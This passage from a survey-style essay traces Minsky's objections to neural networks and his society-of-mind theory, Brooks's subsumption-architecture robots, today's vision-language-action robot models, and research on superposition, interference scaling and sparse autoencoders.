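Minsky's most far-reaching objection was that a unit's net input is a sum, which does not show what was added. A total of 7 could come from 3 + 4 or 9 − 2. Other parts of the mind can therefore use the network's answer but cannot find out the reasons for it. They cannot remove a piece that was wrong or reuse a good piece in a new idea. Minsky expected this to slow learning, because it would become too hard to work out which part was responsible for a success.

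Back-propagation addressed one version of this worry by tracing an error to individual weights, but it does not produce a reason that another part of the system could use. Minsky also knew that the method sometimes forms meaningful hidden units by itself. He argued that a distributed system will get stuck unless it can form clear new concepts from what it has learned. Hinton's family tree network had done so on a tiny scale, but it was still unclear whether much larger networks could.

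Minsky thought symbolic descriptions could be opaque too. Logicians can rewrite any complex statement as a long list of standard pieces, but the result is just as opaque because each piece means almost nothing alone. He did not want to ban opaque methods. People often have to stop thinking and act on the balance of the evidence, and he thought people's own brains were mostly opaque to them.

### Both kinds of machine

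Minsky wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, although many people take him for an enemy of networks because of *Perceptrons*. He answered the question of which approach to pursue by saying that "we must use both". In his report to the Navy, he credited networks with simple learning rules, tolerance of noise and damage, and an ability to find useful generalisations. They work well on problems where many weak clues add up to an answer, which logic handles badly. Symbolic programs are better at dividing a problem into smaller ones, but they have no good way to invent new representations.

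Minsky proposed that some networks would do much of the learning while others supervised their experiments and pushed them towards more orderly representations. Higher levels could then treat the results almost as symbols. Even in the society of mind, most knowledge lies in the connections between processes rather than in symbolic expressions. By 1991 he was calling the quarrel between the two camps a matter of scientific politics, and saying that smart systems would need some "insulationism" to balance their connectionism. He still held this view in 2007, when he told an interviewer that how parts of the brain are insulated might matter more than how they are connected, according to Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*.

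The PDP group also expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, so the two sides agreed more than their disputes suggest. But the PDP researchers hoped to explain every module with the same kind of network, whereas Minsky expected different agencies to need different kinds of representation, with managers to choose among them.

### A theory that nobody built

Minsky never showed that such a society would work. Singh, who was working with Minsky on a successor to the theory, conceded in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of it and no one had tried to implement all of it. Minsky had spread the mechanisms across about 270 one-page essays and left others to work out many of the details. Haase wrote the program NETPLAY to simulate simple societies of agents, but it was a test bed for only parts of the theory.

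Singh describes several projects that tried some of its ideas or resembled it:

- Derivational analogy, from 1983, came directly out of the K-line theory. A program solves a new problem by retrieving the record of how it solved an old one, including the dead ends.
- Pattie Maes built a planning system from a network of simple agents.
- Robert Hearn designed a programming language with K-lines as its basic element, after using several of Minsky's mechanisms to control a simulated robot.
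- Cyc, a database of over a million commonsense facts and rules, keeps them in semi-independent sets that may contradict each other. It contains far less about how to think.
- In blackboard systems, specialist programs read from and write to a shared store. Nobody had built one with thousands of specialists, because they could not understand each other's entries and often conflicted.

The blackboard systems are the most informative case, because they ran into the problems that Minsky's managers were supposed to solve, and nobody had shown that the managers would solve them. Singh contrasts all this with Soar, a programme led by Allen Newell to explain thought with as few mechanisms as possible, which researchers implemented repeatedly. Today's teams of language-model agents resemble Minsky's society only loosely, because each member is a general-purpose system that can read the others' messages.

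Singh suggests that the theory was ahead of its time, in a field that had split into specialities. It may also have been too flexible. If a mind can contain any mixture of mechanisms, an experiment that shows one of them to be wrong does not refute the rest of the theory. Minsky had defended the lack of detail in the 1970s, arguing that details were pointless in a theory that could not make a machine think. But without them, it is hard to say what result would have proved the theory wrong.

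His prediction about large networks is an exception. In 1988 Minsky expected that if a single, highly connected network had to learn several kinds of tasks that need conflicting representations, "the internal interferences will become worse as the networks are increased in size". He also expected such networks to be very hard to train on step-by-step tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, because these require keeping very similar things apart in memory. He added that enthusiasts would disagree and that "only the future will tell which view is more realistic". Three years later he was less certain, writing that uniform networks might stop working beyond a certain size, but that this size might be large enough for every practical purpose.

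## Brooks's alternative: layers of behaviour without a central model

Nobody built all of Minsky's society, but by 1986 Rodney Brooks had a robot running at Minsky's university. Fernholz reports in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile, that Brooks likes to find an assumption that everyone in a field shares and negate it. In the early 1980s, most roboticists assumed that a robot needs an internal model of its surroundings before it can act sensibly.

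Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls this approach sense-model-plan-act. Robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, turned their sensor readings into a model of the room, and a planner then worked out a route using only the model. These robots used the most powerful computers available, in rooms that people had arranged to suit them, but they were still extremely slow, mostly because perception and building the model took so long. Another robot, the Stanford Cart, failed when the sun moved and the shifting shadows caused errors in its estimate of its own position.

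### Allen

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars that measured the distance to the nearest object in each direction. It could also estimate from its wheels how far it had travelled. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Allen's three layers of control.

The lowest layer avoids objects. It treats each sonar reading as an object that pushes the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance:

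F = −Σᵢ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance that sonar i measures, and uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the object. If the total force F exceeds a threshold, the robot moves in the direction of F. For example, an object 1 metre ahead pushes the robot back with a force of 1, and an object 2 metres to the right pushes it left with a force of ¼. If everything else is far away, the robot moves backwards and slightly to the left. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is moving forward and something is right in front of it. With only this layer, Allen would stay in the middle of a room until someone came near, and then hurry away.

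The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picks a random direction and adds it to the repulsive force. Suppose in the example it picks left, with a strength of 1. The sum is 1.25 to the left and 1 backwards, so the robot moves diagonally. This new direction replaces the one from the lowest layer, but the reflex that stops the robot works as before.

The third layer makes the robot explore by finding a distant place and setting a course for it, which replaces the random direction. The repulsive force still applies, so obstacles push the robot off course. The exploring layer gets no direct information about these detours, so it uses the wheels' movement to calculate where the robot has gone and then corrects the course.

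Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. No machine can read another's memory. They only send messages along wires, and a new layer can intervene on the existing wires in two ways:

- Inhibition blocks an existing wire for a short time, so no messages get through.
- Suppression also blocks the original messages, but puts the new layer's message in their place.

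In most of Brooks's robots, either effect lasts for two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. If the exploring layer breaks down and stops sending them, Allen starts wandering again in less than a tenth of a second, and no part of the program has to detect the fault.

### The world as its own model

Brooks explained the reasoning behind this design in *Intelligence without Representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. Classical AI divided intelligence by function, into parts such as perception, planning and action. None of these parts produces behaviour alone, so researchers tested them separately and assumed that the other parts would eventually supply what was missing. Brooks instead divided intelligence by activity, such as avoiding objects or exploring, and gave each activity its own layer connecting sensors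 to motors. A robot with only one layer can therefore act, and its builders can get that layer working in a real room before they add the next.

Brooks thought that separate testing had hidden the hardest part of the problem. In a standard AI puzzle, a program had to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas, using facts such as "one can stand on a box." The researchers who wrote those facts had already decided which objects and properties mattered. Brooks regarded this abstraction as the essence of intelligence. Once researchers had done it, the program only had to search through a few possibilities.

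A robot in a real room does not get this help, but it can sense the room directly. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

Brooks's best example is Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. The modules that produced its behaviour did not send messages to each other. One module used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers. As a result, a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract as usual, although nobody had programmed it to take cans from people.

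Genghis, a one-kilogram, six-legged robot, shows how the layers accumulate. The first layer let it stand up, and the next let it walk without sensing anything. Later layers adjusted its legs to rough ground, lifted them over obstacles and made it follow people. The builders added each ability without changing the earlier ones. No part of the program tracked the position of the body, or even of one whole leg.

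In both cases, the sensors could supply nearly everything the robot needed at that moment. The world is much less useful as a model of things out of sight or yet to happen. Brooks replied to such objections that nobody should dismiss elephants as unintelligent because they do not play chess. That is a fair defence of his robots, though he also claimed to have found the foundation of intelligence in general.

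He based this larger claim partly on evolution. It took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people have had writing for only about 5,000. Brooks inferred that language and reason are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. He rejected the opposite interpretation, that symbols were the crucial invention that made progress fast, because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty, since language may have offered little advantage for most of that period.

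### "It isn't connectionism"

*Intelligence without Representation* compares Brooks's approach with connectionism, because a network of simple machines that exchange messages sounds like a PDP model. Brooks accepted the resemblance but said that connectionists used nearly uniform units and hoped to find the right way to connect them, usually densely. His machines were all different and had few wires between them, especially between layers. He also thought connectionists were hoping that distributed representations would arise spontaneously. He did not share that hope, because he believed representations were unnecessary and existed only in the mind of an observer.

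He added that no connectionist had ever driven a real robot in a real environment. This claim was out of date by the time the paper appeared. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University used back-propagation to train a network with 29 hidden units, which steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Hinton's family tree network had also learned useful distributed representations by then, although on a very small scale.

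Brooks had more in common with Minsky. Both wanted to explain intelligence by the interaction of many unintelligent processes, with no central controller and limited communication between the parts. But Minsky's agencies mostly divide the work by function. In his example of a child building a tower, See and Grasp serve other agents, and neither could build anything alone. Minsky also had managers to settle conflicts and K-lines to restore earlier states of mind, whereas Brooks settled conflicts in advance by wiring one layer to override another.

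| | PDP | Society of mind | Subsumption architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Similar units | Agents of many kinds | Different finite state machines |
| Connections | Usually dense, with weights | Limited, often through managers | Sparse, especially between layers |
| Source of new abilities | Changes to the weights | New managers and K-lines | Layers that a designer adds |
| Representation | Patterns over many units | Many kinds, to suit each agency | Unnecessary, according to Brooks |

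Minsky needed managers and memories for cases such as the child who has to move a blue block to reach a red one. Herbert never had to keep track of a particular target, since it could collect any can, but it worked in real offices.

### Three layers on a robot, six in simulation

Brooks was open about how little he had built. In 1987 the most layers he had run on a physical robot was three, and the most in simulation was six. He did not know how many layers one could add before their interactions became too complicated, or whether networks with fixed wiring could learn. In 1990 he still listed four unsolved problems:

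- getting more than about a dozen modules to cooperate
- combining information from several senses when a task really requires it
- building the connections between modules automatically
- building or modifying the modules themselves automatically

The first problem gets worse quickly as modules are added. Three modules form three pairs that could conflict, but twelve form 66, and a designer may have to decide which module in each pair takes priority.

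Oren Etzioni argued that AI research did not need physical robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993), he accepted for the sake of argument that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment. His group at the University of Washington was developing a "softbot", a software robot that acted in UNIX. Experiments with it were cheap and avoided the mechanics of vision and movement, which he regarded as peripheral to AI. The softbot still had to plan with incomplete information and act before its plans were finished.

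Etzioni separated two properties that Brooks had combined. Brooks called a robot situated if it deals with the here and now of the world instead of an abstract description, and embodied if it has a body and gets immediate feedback from its own actions. Softbots are situated but have no body. The same is true of today's language-model agents, which run a command on a computer, read the result and decide what to do next. Their success supports Etzioni's view that software is a valuable place to develop AI, though it does not show that the same methods will control a robot arm.

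Brooks's approach had its greatest commercial success in vacuum cleaners. He co-founded iRobot, which introduced the Roomba in 2002. The early models covered a floor using simple behaviours such as spiralling and following walls. This method suits vacuuming because cleaning the same spot twice does no harm.

### Large networks in robots

Training has since replaced much of the design work that Brooks's approach required. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces commands for a robot's movements. Developers usually have a person perform a task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, then train the network to imitate the recordings, instead of writing the behaviours and connecting them by hand.

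Many humanoid robots use two such networks, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. A reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into low-level commands. Google DeepMind released such a pair in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected the company's results. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) reported some of the new model's success rates alongside those of an earlier model in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026).

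| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Close the lid of a toolbox | 93% (earlier model 0%) |
| | Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 75% (earlier model 29%) |
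| | Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 52% (earlier model 0%) |

The tests used different robots and hands, so the two versions are not directly comparable. The difference between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is still informative, because only screwing it in requires lining up the thread.

Google DeepMind also tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Song (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, but that the companies did not disclose the number of trials. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets and failures are independent, a robot would get a set of 20 brackets entirely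 right only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰). A factory would probably want a much higher rate before letting the robot work alone.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Brooks still doubts that current methods will give robots skilful hands. He has built humanoids himself, starting with Cog at MIT in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them to factories. But in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks thought investors in humanoids were wasting their money.

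Brooks begins by noting that networks learned to recognise speech, label images and produce language from large amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. For speech, they cut the sound into short frames and separated its frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. For images, they arranged the pixels in a grid and applied the same detectors everywhere. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train their robots largely on videos of people's hands, which do not record touch.

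A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. This shows that she normally relied on touch, but not that a robot must, because she had spent her life learning to use her fingers with touch and had no time to learn another way.

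Some of the evidence since then counts against Brooks. He had recommended a list of fifteen test tasks by his colleague Benjie Holson, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. He had also endorsed Holson's view that the lack of force and touch sensing was a serious limitation. Holson later admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* that he had greatly underestimated what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

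These results refute a general claim that cameras are not enough for delicate work, but cameras may still not be enough for everything that people do with their hands. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag pocket that he cannot see into and picking out the right object by feel. More video of the outside of the bag will not help with that. He also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The Mercedes trial suggests that this may be too pessimistic, although the trial is a proof of concept and not yet a profitable use.

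His older and broader claim about embodiment has held up much worse. In 1990 he argued that an intelligent system must have representations "grounded in the physical world" and extract all its knowledge from physical sensors. Language models learned to write, program and prove theorems mainly from text. Brooks concedes that they did this without the grounding everyone had expected them to need, and says that it made his head spin.

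Machines could prove difficult theorems before they could reliably screw in a light bulb, so perception and movement do seem harder to engineer than much of what people regard as higher thought, as Brooks suspected. Part of the reason may be that the internet contains far more text than recordings of robots at work. But Brooks also expected progress to go from insects upwards, and if reasoning is easier, it apparently does not have to wait until a machine has mastered movement.

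### What the robots represented

Brooks's own laboratory soon built Toto, a robot with a map. Toto had sonars and a compass, and followed walls and corridors while avoiding collisions. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused behaviour came to represent that landmark and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring ones. When Toto returned to the landmark, that behaviour became active again. Activation spreading through the links from the goal's behaviour guided the robot from one landmark to the next until it reached the goal.

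Brooks called the map "totally distributed", meaning that no central program stored or read it. In the PDP group's terms, it is a local representation, because each node stands for one landmark. The spreading activation resembles that in McClelland's model of the Jets and the Sharks, although Brooks insisted in the same paper that his work was unrelated to neural networks.

Toto is hard to reconcile with the view that representations exist only in the mind of an observer, because the robot would go the wrong way if its links did not correspond to the layout of the building. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it by rejecting central control. This interpretation fits Toto very well but Allen less well, since Allen's sonar readings were a fleeting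 record of its surroundings, while Shakey's planner used a lasting model.

The philosopher David Kirsh accepted in 1991 that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts, but he argued that concepts make perception, learning and control much easier, so a creature that has them can do far more. The later history of the Roomba supports him. The robot already worked without a map, but in 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build one, which let it clean in straight rows and, after recharging, return to where it had stopped.

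Brooks's warning against complete models of the world has held up better. The vision-language-action model works from current camera images, and the robots in the Mercedes trial did not first build a full symbolic description of the factory. The model also has internal patterns of activation that it learned in training, so its designers avoided a hand-written model of the world by a connectionist route that Brooks had rejected.

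### Fast and slow layers

A robot with a slow planner and a fast controller resembles Allen in one way. Its higher layer decides where to go and checks what actually happened, while its lower layer deals with what is immediately in front of it. Tests of general-purpose language models, which can control robots to some extent, suggest that this division of labour is useful. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that the models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move.

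Speed is one reason. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that language models need processing time between commands and that the internet connection adds further delay. Google's planner is designed to be quick, but its average error in identifying a critical moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, is 0.96 seconds, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. A cup can slip from a hand in much less time than that, and the clock in most of Brooks's robots would tick 24 times.

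The differences from the subsumption architecture are also large. Allen's lowest layer was useful before the others existed, whereas a vision-language-action model normally needs an instruction before it acts. The planner gives the controller a description of what to do, which is the kind of internal message that Herbert did not use. At Mercedes, the planner also kept track of the whole task.

Such robots are closer to a design that Brooks had dismissed. By 1991 several researchers were putting a symbolic planner on top of a reactive layer like his. Brooks thought this improved performance slightly but only briefly postponed the problems caused by the planner's limitations. Other roboticists disagreed, and in 1998 Erann Gat described how several groups had independently arrived at similar designs, with a fast controller, a slow planner and a layer between them that chose what to do next.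 Today's robots replace the hand-written planner and controller with trained networks, but keep much of this arrangement.

Brooks has also doubted that language models could help robots much. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him from an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The low success rates for fiddly tasks give him some support if the hard problems are in handling objects. But understanding an instruction and dividing it into steps were also hard for robots, and language models have made both much easier.

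Brooks's view of planning has changed too. In the 2025 essay he criticises current methods because they learn a direct mapping from sensor readings to the robot's next action. He suggests that people handling objects often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He wants robots to learn such plans, and wonders whether a finite state machine might represent them.

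## Does sharing units among many concepts cause growing interference?

Minsky predicted in 1988 that if one highly connected network learned tasks that need conflicting representations, the interference inside it would get worse as the network grew. Language models have since become much larger, and a single model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems better than its smaller predecessors could. This is evidence against the prediction but not a direct test of it, because interference could have grown while other advantages of size outweighed it. A direct test has to measure how interference between the concepts in a network changes with the network's size.

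### Why wider layers have less interference

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern over the units of a layer, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the active features. In a layer with d units, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other. A network can store more than d features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

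To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adds up the products. If every direction has length 1 and only this feature is active, the result is 1. Each other active feature changes the result by its overlap with this one. For random directions, the size of the disturbance follows in four steps:

1. The squares of a direction's d entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√d.
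2. The overlap of two directions is a sum of d products, each of size about 1/d.
3. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √d. The typical overlap is √d × 1/d = 1/√d.
4. If k other features are active, their overlaps also have random signs, so together they add noise of about √k × 1/√d = √(k/d).

With 25 other features active, the noise is √(25/100) = 0.5 in a layer of 100 units and √(25/10,000) = 0.05 in a layer of 10,000. Suppose the next layer detects a feature whenever the result exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, the next layer will wrongly detect about 16 percent of the absent features when it reads from the narrow layer and practically none when it reads from the wide one.

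In the formula, noise depends on k, the number of features active at once, and not on the number stored, so superposition depends on sparse activity. A network might have a feature for every famous person, but few sentences mention more than one or two of them. If k were always a quarter of the layer's width d, the noise would stay at 0.5 however wide the layer became.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate the need for sparsity. Red, green and blue are represented as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). If every colour contains at most two of the three primaries, each point stands for only one colour.

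They also prove how many features can be active at once before a simple network can no longer identify them. With d units and n stored features, the limit is on the order of d/log n for nearly all random sets of active features, provided that the directions are well spread out. The limit that guarantees success for every possible set is on the order of √d. With 10,000 units and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

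### Networks that learn to share units

Random directions show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration. Their networks squeeze a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make x′ resemble x, and errors on important features count for more.

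In one experiment, the network had two hidden units to represent five features. When every feature was active in every example, it represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of the examples, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

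The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why opposite pairs are a good solution. Suppose two features share one hidden unit, and one sets it to +1 and the other to −1. When only one is active, the other reads as −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so there is no error. When both are active, they cancel and the network misses both. If each is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected error of p. Sharing therefore reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02 at p = 0.1, but increases it when p is above 0.5.

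These networks were tiny and only had to reproduce their input. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, which also have to calculate something new from the features they store.

Calculation is more demanding than storage. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When training used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, although its outputs were somewhat too small. Each input then used 5 to 7 hidden units, and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs.

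The survey also cites a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network with m units per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features, whereas a single layer can store exponentially many. That limit rises faster than the width, so it gives no reason to expect more interference in larger networks.

### Overlap in real language models

A language model's prediction error falls steadily as the model gets larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason for this. In one set of experiments, they trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 10 to 100 hidden units, on 1,000 features, some common and some rare. They controlled how much superposition each network used by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

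Networks with little superposition stored only the most common features, and their error depended on how often the missing features occurred. Networks with strong superposition stored all the features, and their error was inversely proportional to the width m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The geometry predicts this, because the typical overlap between features is 1/√m and the squared error depends on the square of the overlap. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower error, so in these experiments sharing was better than leaving features out.

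Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). A language model has an output direction for each token (a word or part of a word) that it can predict. It has tens of thousands of tokens but far fewer dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as in the small networks.

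The part of the prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), where m is the model's width, so doubling the width cuts that part by almost half. Liu and colleagues used published results to infer an exponent of 0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

The shrinking overlaps are direct evidence against Minsky, because he expected interference to increase and wider models had less of it. But the overlaps concern tokens at the output, so they are little evidence about the more abstract concepts in earlier layers. The explanation of the prediction error is less certain, because an exponent close to 1 could have other causes. As Shi and colleagues point out, these measurements also do not identify what makes the error fall in the rest of the network.

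### Many languages in one network

Minsky's prediction was about tasks that conflict, and tokens of the same language may not conflict much. Different languages are a better test, because engineers can train a model on one language or many and measure its error on each. Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it worse at each of them, which engineers call the curse of multilinguality.

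Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied this in 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They fitted a formula for a model's error on one language:

error = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text in that language. L is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The exponent 0.11 means that languages compete for the model's capacity, but the exponent −0.04 means that a model needs slightly less text in each language when it learns several.

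To quadruple the number of languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less per language. Training then takes about 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8 times as much computation. Four separate models of the original size, each trained on a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much computation and four times as many parameters. Sharing therefore saves little computation in training, but it replaces four models with one that is 1.4 times the size of each.

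In this formula the competition never disappears, because going from one language to four multiplies the middle term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, for a model of any size. But the term shrinks as N increases, so the added error shrinks too. Longpre and colleagues also saw this in their measurements, where larger models lost less from additional languages.

The results for pairs of languages were more mixed. Longpre and colleagues compared bilingual models of 2 billion parameters with models trained on one language. Their score is 0 if the second language makes no difference and negative if it interferes. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Pairs averaged −0.23 if they shared a script and −0.39 if they did not. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, whereas Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Interference between languages is common at this size, and Minsky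 was right that it depends on how well the tasks fit together.

Speech and text may be a harder test than multiple languages, because even unrelated languages have a lot in common. In 2023 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta trained more than 250 models on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. In small models, some kinds interfered with each other. The researchers used a formula to predict that a large enough model would instead benefit from the combination, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text did outperform separate models trained on each.

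The networks in all these experiments learned their tasks together, since a network that learns one task after another can lose its ability to do the earlier ones. Many of today's largest language models are mixtures of experts, so they are not quite the uniform networks that Minsky had in mind. Most of the smaller models in these studies were uniform, and they show the same trend.

### Units that respond to one concept

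A network can avoid interference altogether by giving each concept its own unit. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has long defended such local codes, which the PDP group considered wasteful. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) argue in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* that short-term memory creates a need for them. When a network holds several words at once as patterns over the same units, the patterns may become impossible to tell apart, a problem Hinton and colleagues had described in 1986.

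Bowers and colleagues trained a PDP network to hold several words at once. It developed units that responded to a single letter or a single word, and more of them when it had to hold more words. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), by the same group, proposes that selective units also help with generalisation.

This result counts against the view that learning always leads to distributed codes, since nobody had built the local ones in. It does not show that short-term memory requires local codes. The networks of Elhage and colleagues could hold several features at once in shared units, as long as few were active together. They produced both local and distributed codes, and the most important features kept their own dimensions longest as activity became sparser.

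Large networks contain both kinds too. Some units in image networks respond clearly to one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle, but according to Elhage and colleagues such units seem rare in language models. A selective unit may also be only one of many that represent a concept. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind removed units from image networks and found that units responding mainly to one class of image were no more important to accuracy than the others.

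The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a unit can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose that two features have directions at right angles to each other in a layer of two units, but at 45 degrees to the units. Both units then respond to both features, although the features do not interfere. Examining one unit at a time is therefore a poor way to find out what a network represents.

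### Taking the sums apart

Minsky also objected that a sum doesn't show what was added to produce it. If the sum is a single number, the parts can't be recovered. But a layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers at once, and if only a few features are active and their directions are known, researchers can usually work out which features were added. Nobody has a list of a trained network's directions, so researchers have to estimate them.

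The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations x of one layer. It has its own hidden layer z, often 16 to 64 times as large as x, and its training minimises:

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error of the reconstruction x′. The second penalizes having many active hidden units, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each set of activations from only a few. Researchers then treat each hidden unit as a candidate feature and look at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they raised its activation far above the normal range, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

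A method can find a few striking features and still miss many others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are missed, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic of two tests, some features were common and most were rare. All four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

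By the earlier formula, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of about 0.45, so this was a hard test. Noise was only part of the problem, however. When all the features were equally common, the best type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover nearly all the features, but most of the autoencoders reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding those features.

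Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers use indirect tests, such as whether a person or another model can describe what activates a feature. Korznikov and colleagues showed that these tests are too easy. They fixed part of each sparse autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to those values, and trained the rest on activations from real models. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's stored knowledge, compared with 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that sparse autoencoders have found the network's own features. They may still find something real, since even the partly random versions could learn something in training.

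Single directions may not fully describe some of what they miss. Shi and colleagues note that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Other methods are meant to explain what the network does with its features. For example, a transcoder approximates the computation of part of a layer using sparse features, and parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into components.

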